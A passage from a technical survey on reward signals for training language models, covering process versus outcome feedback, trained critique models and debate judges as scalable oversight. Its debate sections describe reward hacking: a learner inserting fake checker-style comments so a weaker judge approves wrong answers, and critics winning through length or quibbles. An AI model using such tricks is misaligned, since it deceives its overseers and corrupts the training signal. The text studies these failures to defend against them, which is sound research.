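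Two features of the result limit its use for language models. First, in Setlur and colleagues' setup, as is usual for language models, the situation is all the text so far, so the last step identifies the whole solution. That makes C as large as the ratio for whole solutions. Process feedback needs coverage too, so the comparison between outcome and process feedback still holds, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for either. Second, under the bound, the data needed can grow with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the steps can require eight times as many solutions.

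*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) assumes that no step in a chain is redundant and reaches a different conclusion. Under this assumption, outcome feedback leaves the learner to search for the step that went wrong. Process feedback needs about 6.7 times fewer labelled examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100, which is the number of steps divided by its natural logarithm. The two results are compatible because a factor of 6.7 is well within the growth that Jia and colleagues' theorem allows, but the difference would still matter to a developer who pays for labels.

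Jia and colleagues also prove that progress measured with any finisher is a valid process reward, meaning that the learner with the highest total progress also has the highest true reward. Rewarding the chance of success itself has no such guarantee and can favour a worse learner. The theorem concerns only the best possible learner, not how quickly training finds it, so it cannot be used to tell good finishers from bad ones.

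### Fineness or content

What the overseer measures seems to explain more of the gains than how finely it measures. Wang and colleagues' learners improved by about four points while still getting one verdict per answer. Rahman and colleagues' overseer with written reasons also gave one verdict per answer, and it beat the answer checker. Progress rewards arrive at every step, but they add almost nothing to the outcome reward when they come from a very strong finisher, a very weak one or the learner itself.

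The best evidence that finer feedback helps comes from comparisons that keep the overseer the same. Rahman and colleagues gained about three points by applying the whole-answer advantage only to the steps whose verdicts agreed with it, and Agrawal and colleagues gained about one point by crediting each step separately. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, step labels from the large model worked better than whole-answer labels from the same model, though only for selecting answers. *Rewarding Progress* reported larger savings, but it changed both the fineness of the feedback and what the feedback measured, so the savings can't be attributed to fineness alone. All of these experiments used mathematics, where solutions divide fairly naturally into steps.

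A developer can therefore start with one verdict per answer from an overseer that reads the reasoning, and add step rewards if every answer in many groups still fails. Before training a progress verifier, it is worth testing the finisher by cutting 100 of the learner's solutions short, sampling four possible next steps for each, and having the finisher complete the solution 16 times from each step. This takes 6,400 completions, fewer than the number of answers *DAPO* grades in one round. If the finisher's success rates differ no more between next steps than they would by chance, its progress rewards will teach the learner very little.

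## Testing critiques by the revisions they produce

Unlike a grade on each step, a written critique can explain a mistake and propose a change. But a critique can correctly identify a mistake and still leave the learner unable to fix it. Critique models, or critics, usually give a verdict along with their comments, so developers often test them by how often the verdict is right. Developers can instead have the learner revise its answer after reading the critique and measure whether the revision is better.

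Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) measured both in *RefCritic*. They collected about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained two 14-billion-parameter models to imitate them. Each critic then commented on the 2025 AIME answers of the model it was built from.

| Learner | Critic | Verdict accuracy | Learner's score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
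| Qwen2.5 14B | None | – | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | The learner itself | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Trained by imitation | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill 14B | None | – | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill 14B | The learner itself | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Trained by imitation | 78.9% | 51.4% |

The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5 need some caution because this learner solves only about 14% of the problems. If the tested answers had the usual mix of correct and incorrect, a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of the time. R1-Distill is a better test because it solves about half of the problems. Imitation raised its critic's accuracy by 7.4 points, but the revised answers scored slightly lower than those produced with the untrained critic.

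Tang and colleagues found two causes in the trained critics' output. The critics often reached the right verdict by shallow or faulty reasoning, and those built from Qwen2.5 still wrote fewer than 500 tokens on average. They also tended to point out a mistake without explaining how to correct it, since some of their suggestions were vague and others only restated the problem. The training had not tested whether the learner could use the comments.

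### A reward for the verdict and the revision

Their remedy was to train the critic further by GRPO with a two-part reward. Let c be 1 if the learner's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let ĉ be the critic's verdict. When the critic correctly rejects an answer, the learner writes m revisions, eight in these experiments. The reward is

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\hat c=c]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\hat c=c=0]\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[y_i=a],$$

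where yᵢ is the final answer of revision i, a is the right answer and λ is the weight of the second part. With λ = 1, a critic that correctly rejects an answer earns 1.25 if two of the eight revisions succeed. Correctly approving an answer earns 1, and any wrong verdict earns 0.

If all eight critiques in a GRPO group correctly reject an answer, only the revision part can separate the useful ones from the rest.

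Sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained the critic on the verdict alone for 600 steps, then added the revision part for another 300. The table shows Qwen2.5's scores after revision with critics at different stages of training.

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then the verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
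| Then more steps with the verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or the same extra steps with both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

On the 2025 AIME, the verdict reward accounts for 4.6 of the 6.2 points gained after imitation, and the revision reward for the other 1.6. Training for accurate verdicts therefore helped the learner, although imitating critiques with accurate verdicts had not. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning led the critic to examine answers more closely, since its output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. The revision reward's contribution is less certain, because each AIME has only 30 problems. With R1-Distill, adding the revision reward raised the 2025 score by 1.2 points but lowered the 2024 score by 0.7.

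### Judging and helping as separate skills

Critics can also be rewarded solely for whether the revision succeeds. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained critics this way on programming tasks, where running the revised code shows whether it works. But in *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that critics trained only on revisions of mathematics answers remained poor at judging whether answers were correct.

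Rewarding correct revisions made the critics too cautious. They seldom spoiled a right answer, but they left most wrong ones uncorrected. Rewarding the change in correctness from first answer to revision had the same effect, which makes sense because the critic cannot affect the first answer's score. Rewarding mainly the correction of wrong answers made the critics too aggressive, and they spoiled more right answers. In every case, the critics got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other.

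Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic on verdicts first. They then rewarded it for successful revisions, while keeping a reward for correct verdicts and a KL penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learner on MATH.

| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Learner's score after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% |
| Trained by imitation | 66.5% | 44.2% |
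| Rewarded for revisions only | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Rewarded for verdicts, then for both | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The critic rewarded only for revisions was 9 points less accurate than the one rewarded only for verdicts, but the learner did equally well with either. Rewarding the critic for both worked best.

A critic's accuracy was even less closely tied to its usefulness on TheoremQA, a set of harder questions that includes physics and finance. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 21.6% on its own and 29.8% after revising with the imitation critic, whose verdicts were only 24.4% accurate. Revising with the fully trained critic, which was 51.1% accurate, raised the score only slightly more, to 30.4%. A critic that approved every answer would have been 21.6% accurate, so the imitation critic was probably approving almost everything. Most of the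 gain may have come from letting the model answer twice.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewarding critiques for looking good with rewarding them for leading to good revisions. In the first method, a language model chose the better of two critiques. In the second, the learner revised its answer five times after each critique, and the same language model compared each revision with the original answer. The critic's reward was the share of comparisons the revisions won, with ties counted as half.

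They tested the critics on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 comparing the revisions with the originals. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic led to revisions that won 75.8% of the time. Training on preferred critiques lowered this to 72.9%, while training on revisions raised it to 84.3%. When the learners revised without a critique, their revisions won 72.6% of the time, so the critic trained on preferred critiques added almost nothing. The two training methods also used different objectives, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

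Human readers also valued critiques that did not lead to better revisions. Three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 answers, along with the revisions that followed. They preferred the revision-trained critic's comments to those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 66% of cases, and preferred Llama's in 15.5%. The gap was much smaller between the revision-trained critic and the critic trained on preferred critiques, at 38% to 29.5%. But in both comparisons, the students preferred the revisions that followed the revision-trained critic's comments by about 20 percentage points. The critic trained on preferred critiques tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions. In one case it asked for citations to academic studies, and the learner made things up.

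### Critiques the learner can carry out

Whether a suggestion is useful also depends on the learner. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 writing prompts in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They first replaced a small critic with a larger one from the same model family, keeping the learner and its draft the same. They then replaced the learner with a larger one, keeping the draft and critique the same. GPT-oss 120B rated the critiques and how fully the learner followed them, and the benchmark's evaluator measured how much the text improved. The table gives the range of changes on 10-point scales.

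| Change | Rating of the critique | How fully the learner followed it | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (five comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger learner (four comparisons) | No change | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote better-rated critiques, but the same learner gained little from them. Larger learners gained more from identical critiques.

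In one example, an 8-billion-parameter learner wrote a martial-arts story. The 8-billion-parameter critic asked for a rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and the learner made most of these changes. The 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. Its critique was rated higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the learner adopted only isolated parts of it. The learner scored 3.50 for following this critique, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

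The comparison has two weaknesses. Larger critics improved the ratings by at most a third of a point, so even perfect ratings would have predicted only a small gain. A larger learner can also improve a smaller model's draft without any critique, and this part of the study did not measure by how much. Larger learners followed the critique more fully, which is better evidence that they made more use of it.

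A learner may also ignore a critique it could act on. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising models to solve 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In a pipeline, a reviewer sent comments to a solver. In a group discussion, three models criticised a shared draft and all had to approve it. In the pipeline, 86.1% of the reviewer's warnings pointed to real errors, compared with 64.4% of warnings in the discussion. But useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. The discussion also solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%). It used about 50% more tokens and differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of acting on criticism. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each comment made the pipeline's results worse.

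*Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models resist outside feedback. Its experiments ruled out three possible causes (the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning) but did not find the real one.

### Scoring critique, uptake and improvement together

Rewarding a critic based on the revision can give it credit for an improvement the learner would have made anyway, but judging the critique alone can reward advice the learner cannot follow. Kim and colleagues try to avoid both errors with a score called TAISCORE. GPT-oss 120B reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision together, then rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the learner followed it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether the revision still fits the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

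They trained an 8-billion-parameter critic with GRPO, sampling four critiques of each draft and having the same learner revise the draft after each one. For comparison, they trained two other critics of the same size, one on ratings of the critique and one on whether the revision beat the draft. The learner, Qwen3 8B, initially scored 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench. The table shows, for each critic, how many points the learner gained from a single revision and from training on revisions made with that critic's help.

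| Feedback | Gain from one revision | Gain after training the learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.97 | – |
| General advice, the same for every draft | +1.01 | – |
| TAISCORE critic's comments on a different draft | +0.55 | – |
| GPT-oss 120B, no extra training | +1.49 | +3.08 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the critique | +1.90 | +2.85 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the revision | +2.11 | +3.30 |
| 8B critic rewarded by TAISCORE | +2.78 | +3.63 |
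| The same, retrained as the learner changed | – | +4.39 |

One revision using comments from the best critic, an 8-billion-parameter model, raised scores by 2.78 points, but a second attempt alone would have raised them by 0.97. Subtracting that amount leaves a gain of 1.81 points from the 8-billion-parameter critic and 0.52 from the 120-billion-parameter critic. Comments written for a different draft produced worse results than no comments, so the gain depended on what the critic had written about that specific draft.

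### From one revision to lasting improvement

A critic can help with a revision without teaching the learner anything. In the experiments by Tang, Xi, Yu and their colleagues, the learner's parameters stayed fixed while the critic was trained, so the learner did better only with the critic's help. Every question required a first answer, a critique and a revision.

Xi and colleagues compared this arrangement with training the learner directly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 45.7% on MATH without a critic and 58.4% with their critic. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic raised the model's score to 49.8%, or 52.4% when it took the most common of three answers. Training the model to correct its own answers raised its score to 56.5%, so it could get most of the critic's benefit without using a critic when answering.

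The last column of the table above shows the lasting improvement from critiques that Kim and colleagues measured. For each prompt, a judge that could not see the critique compared the revision with the draft. The researchers then trained the learner by direct preference optimisation on 6,000 pairs in which the judge had preferred the revision, and tested it without a critic.

The 8-billion-parameter critic still beat the 120-billion-parameter one, but by 0.55 points instead of 1.29. Selecting pairs probably narrowed the gap by discarding the revisions that a poor critique had failed to improve. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with three sets of answers from each trained learner, and the scores varied by only about 0.1 points. But they did not repeat the training, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap. They also did not train a learner on revisions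 written without a critique, so the figures show which critic taught best but not how much any of them added to revision and selection alone.

The best critic was the one trained for the learner it critiqued. Critics trained to help Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B raised the 8B learner's score after training by 2.29 and 2.75 points, while the critic trained for the 8B learner raised it by 3.63. Retraining the critic twice as the learner improved added another 0.76 points, which fits the earlier evidence that an overseer needs to keep up with what the learner currently writes.

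A judge's written comments can also affect training even when the learner never reads them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used judges' verdicts as rewards for open-ended answers and varied what the judges wrote. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best learner in 12 of 16 settings. The paper suggests that when the critique comes first, a weak judge may write a faulty one and then adapt its verdict to it.

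### Relying on a model's ratings

In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-oss 120B rated the critiques, supplied the critic's reward and chose the training pairs. If it overrates long and ambitious critiques, the larger critics may not have written better ones, which would explain their small effect on the learner. The result would then no longer show that good critiques can fail to help. Either way, a rating that fails to predict revisions is a poor basis for a developer's choice of critic.

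Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 critiques and revisions. It agreed with the original judge on 77.9% of the pairs where both had a preference. This check covered TAISCORE, not the separate rating of critiques. It also used critiques written before the critic was trained, so it cannot show whether the critic later learned to match its judge's particular preferences.

Stronger evidence comes from three students who compared the trained learners' writing without knowing which learner had produced it. They preferred the learner taught by the TAISCORE critic on 35 prompts and the one taught by GPT-oss 120B on 7, and saw no difference on another 7. This supports the claim that the TAISCORE critic was the better teacher, but it does not show whether the ratings measured the quality of the critiques.

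Human ratings of critiques may not settle that question, because people disagree about critiques more than about revisions. In Yu and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on 58.5% to 63% of critiques and 73.5% to 79.5% of revisions. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking both verdicts and revisions against known answers.

When there is no answer key, the judge of the revisions apparently does not need to be very accurate. Yu and colleagues trained the same critic with six judges. Five of the judges scored between 69.7% and 90.1% on *RewardBench*, and the critics trained with them produced revisions that won 82.6% to 84.7% of comparisons, though the most accurate judge did not produce the best critic. The sixth judge scored 54.2%, close to chance, and its critic did clearly worse, with revisions that won 77.5% of comparisons.

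### Useful comments from weak critics

A critic may not need to solve the problem itself if it only has to help the learner use what the learner already knows. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a weak model that cannot supply reliable labels may still notice a missing condition or an unchecked case. They had Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticise answers by the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Revision raised the larger model's single-attempt score from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions.

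They then tested how much the choice of critique matters by reusing a single critique for all the model's first answers to each question. Where such critiques existed, the best was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the worst was one that had done the reverse. The table shows how often at least one of 16 final answers was correct.

| Feedback | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
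| None, no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A separate critique for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best critique, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random critique, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, the best critique helped considerably, while the worst cancelled the benefit of revising. On IFEval, even the worst critique produced 10 of the 13 points gained with separate critiques. This suggests that most of the IFEval gain came from the second attempt, but Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique. Reused critiques may have worked because they contained general guidance, or because some of them gave the answer away, a problem that Tang and colleagues filtered out of their training data.

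To make the gains last, Jin and colleagues trained the learner to behave as if it had already read the critique. The learner writes answers, the weak critic comments on them, and the learner revises. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the comments relevant and useful. The learner then goes through its original answer again and trains to match the next-token probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives with the critique in view. This is a form of on-policy distillation, with the loss

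$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,x,f,y_{<t})\big),$$

where x is the question, y the original answer and f the critique. After each round, the learner writes new answers and the critic comments on those.

Phi-4's average on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there until the end of training. The second experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter critic and a 4-billion-parameter learner on 129 GPQA questions. The learner's average on 121 other GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. The evidence for lasting improvement is much better for following instructions than for scientific reasoning.

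### What the answer key leaves of weak oversight

Jin and colleagues use a filter that requires knowing which revised answers are correct, even though they present their method as a way to supervise models whose work nobody can reliably check. A developer who knew which answers were correct could reward them directly, and the study does not compare the two approaches. It also reports no run without the filter, so it is unclear whether the weak critic helped the learner reach correct answers it would otherwise have missed or whether most of the improvement came from the filter.

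A critique can pass the filter without having helped. If the learner was right before the critique and stays right afterwards, the critique passes the correctness test, and only the check for relevance and usefulness could exclude it. Without known answers, that check would be the whole filter. Training would then depend on ratings of critiques, which predicted revisions poorly in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

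The results without training are less affected, because known answers were used only to grade the final answers and pick the best and worst critiques. These results support the narrower claim that comments from a weaker model can help a stronger one revise. Kim and colleagues' study used no answer key, but it does not fill the gap in the training evidence, because the judge that supplied the reward and chose the training pairs had 15 times as many parameters as the learner.

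Developers can reduce the dependence on known answers by training a critic on problems that have them and using it on problems that don't. Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on mathematics problems with answer keys, then used it to critique a 72-billion-parameter model's TheoremQA answers without seeing a key. The larger model's score rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. To test whether such a critic can also teach, a developer could train one copy of the larger model on the revisions it wrote after critique, without filtering them by correctness, and a second copy on revisions written without critique.

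## Using a debate judge's verdict as a reward

The critics described so far help the learner revise its answer. In debate, a critic tries to get the answer rejected, and a judge reads both sides before deciding. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The judge's verdict is the debaters' reward, and the game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A judge who could not find a mistake alone might still recognise it when an opponent points it out. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

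### Early tests of debate judges

Most early experiments tested whether a judge picks the right answer more often after reading a debate, and did not use the verdict for training. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that it does when only the debaters can see the passage that a question is about. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on those tasks. Part of the gain in the first paper probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge could not otherwise see.

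Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters by having a model argue against itself. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. This kind of training can make a model better at arguing, but we can't tell from it whether the model's own answers improve.

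### A judge that gets worse as the reward rises

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the learner's own answers. The learner was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model already trained by imitation, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems came from a private collection similar to the AIME, with half held out for validation. The judge itself solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The learner started slightly below that and soon passed it.

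The learner's reward came from one of three sources. In the first, an answer checker compared the learner's final answer with the answer key. In the second, the baseline, the judge read the learner's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the third, the learner also played a critic, under a different prompt, and the judge read both the solution and the critique. The last two used the answer key only to measure results.

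The judge voted eight times on each solution. If vᵢ is 1 when vote i accepts the answer and 0 when it rejects it, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{solver}}=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}v_i,\qquad r_{\text{critic}}=1-r_{\text{solver}}.$$

If six of the judge's eight votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. When the judge is equally likely to vote either way, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.18. Averaging reduces this noise, but it does not help against a trick that sways the judge every time.

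In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It can be written in terms of the factor J from the discussion of random errors:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=J\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}},$$

where p is the share of answers that are correct and q the share that the judge approves. For random errors on a single prompt, this is also the factor by which a faulty checker weakens GRPO's standardised signal, so it is closer to teaching usefulness than plain accuracy is.

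Suppose 70% of a learner's answers are correct, and the judge approves 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The average score is 0.755 and the MCC is 0.69. The learner then finds a trick that leads the judge to approve 98% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The average score rises to 0.926 and the MCC falls to 0.32, although the learner solves no more problems than before.

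The baseline learner found tricks of this kind. It added comments to its solutions that imitated the judge or an opponent, as if someone had already checked the work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

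With a critic in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The solver still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks. Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking than the baseline, and making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

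### What the 45% figure measures

Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the answer checker. The performance gap recovered is therefore

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%.$$

This calculation starts from a learner that the judge had already trained, so the figure is not comparable with the shares reported in studies of weak labellers. The figure is also imprecise because the gap is narrow. The answer checker's result comes from one run and has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Varying that result alone within its margin gives a recovered share anywhere from about 34% to 66%.

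There is better evidence that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's. Kenton and colleagues pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs and put the probability at 99.87%. They note that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent.

Comparing peaks also leaves out debate's main advantage, which is that stopping training late does little harm. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the baseline has peaked, and will probably stop too early or too late.

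Debate took longer to reach its peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the learner to write solutions. The other half trained it to write critiques, which are not needed after training. Accuracy stopped improving about 40% of the way through the run, at a lower level than with the answer checker, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why.

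### Keeping the critic from winning too easily

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When nearly all the solver's scores are close to zero, it has few differences to learn from, as with unanimous groups.

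Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, enforced by a penalty, prevented this. All three gave similar accuracy, but they leave the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default teaches the players to hack the judge, unless the rules restrict them.

The critic learned the same behaviour whether its prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to argue against the solution, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problem. The reward overrode the solver's instructions too. When a prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, training still raised its accuracy to about the usual peak.

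Another experiment tested whether the critic's ability or the judge's response to the critic limited progress. Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, using the answer key. When the critic was rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When it was rewarded for the judge reaching the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic evidently learned to recognise wrong answers faster than it learned to convince the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to give a clear signal, or the judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely, but Kenton and colleagues did not test these explanations.

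### Better answers from a judge under attack

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and got a different result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's answers kept improving even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques and the judge came to reject many correct solutions.

The two kinds of exploitation affect the solver differently. The baseline solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment raised its own reward for wrong answers, so training reinforced the trick. A harsh critique lowers the reward for both right and wrong answers, and if it lowers both by the same amount, the solver's advantages do not change. The solver stops learning only when harsh critiques succeed so often that the judge no longer scores right answers above wrong ones.

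Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used MATH, and their learner, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve and judge most of its problems. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which left more room for improvement, so some of the gain may have come from learning to work within that limit. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and limited the length of critiques.

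The results conflict less than they appear to, since critics also exploited the judge in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits. A third experiment had a worse outcome. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on a version of debate in which a prover makes claims and an estimator assesses them. Although the rewards followed the theory closely, training converged on strategies that exploited the estimator.

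### Higher judge scores without training

Debate's benefit on fixed answers varies widely between models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, and asked weaker models whether the solutions were correct. In the debates, a critic chose whether to agree with the solution. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the solver defends its answer and nobody replies.

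*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) updates the study and adds mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 for correct solutions and its F1 for wrong ones.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
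| Code | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

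The original study covered the first five rows. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of them and made no clear difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain on code for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions, which should matter for training because wrong approvals are the errors that a learner can exploit.

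Consultancy is a weak baseline for mathematics, however, because the solver's defence made every judge less accurate there. The baseline in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment matches the column where the judge sees only the solution. Compared with that column, full debate raised accuracy by 15 to 19 points in the first three rows and by about 5 for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics. It made little difference in three other rows and lowered the smallest judge's accuracy on mathematics by 5 points.

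Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures in the original study. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The share of correct verdicts in which gpt-oss 20B did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Because they are based on only five pairs of models, the two conditions are a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule.

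Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. The Qwen3.5 35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder problems probably account for part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just accepts the critic's conclusion. That works well when the critic is free to agree that a solution is correct. In the training game, however, a critic earns more reward by getting every solution rejected, and a judge that follows it could become much less accurate. A judge's high score with an untrained critic is therefore weak evidence that it will do well with a critic trained to win.

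### Selection as a cheap substitute for training

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to predict the effects of training without doing any. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), they sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question. A weaker judge scored the results, and they calculated which solutions best-of-n selection would favour. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, its chance of selection is

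$$\Big(\frac{k}{N}\Big)^{n}-\Big(\frac{k-1}{N}\Big)^{n}.$$

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution's chance of being chosen rises from 2% to 18%. Increasing n simulates a solver being optimized more strongly for the judge's verdict. The same calculation with the order reversed simulates a critic that gets better at attacking.

On programming questions, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate, as in reward hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the solver rebut the critic raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques had no detectable benefit over using ordinary ones.

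Unlike this last result, the training experiments suggest that a fixed critic is not enough. Kenton and colleagues report that fixed critics did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs, and conclude that the critic must train alongside the solver. The selection study's main question set had only 28 items, too few to detect a small benefit. Selection also works on one question at a time and can choose only among answers that the original model already writes. It cannot reproduce a trick that a learner discovers on some problems and then uses on all of them, as the baseline solver did when it imitated the judge.

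When Kenton and colleagues trained the learner on a fifth of the data, it hacked the judge sooner. What it learned about persuading the judge also carried over to new problems better than the mathematics it learned. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### Starting accuracy and accuracy that lasts

No published experiment has measured how much debate improves several judges on fixed answers and then trained a learner with each judge, so there is no correlation like those for reward model benchmarks. The closest evidence comes from a test in which Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words.

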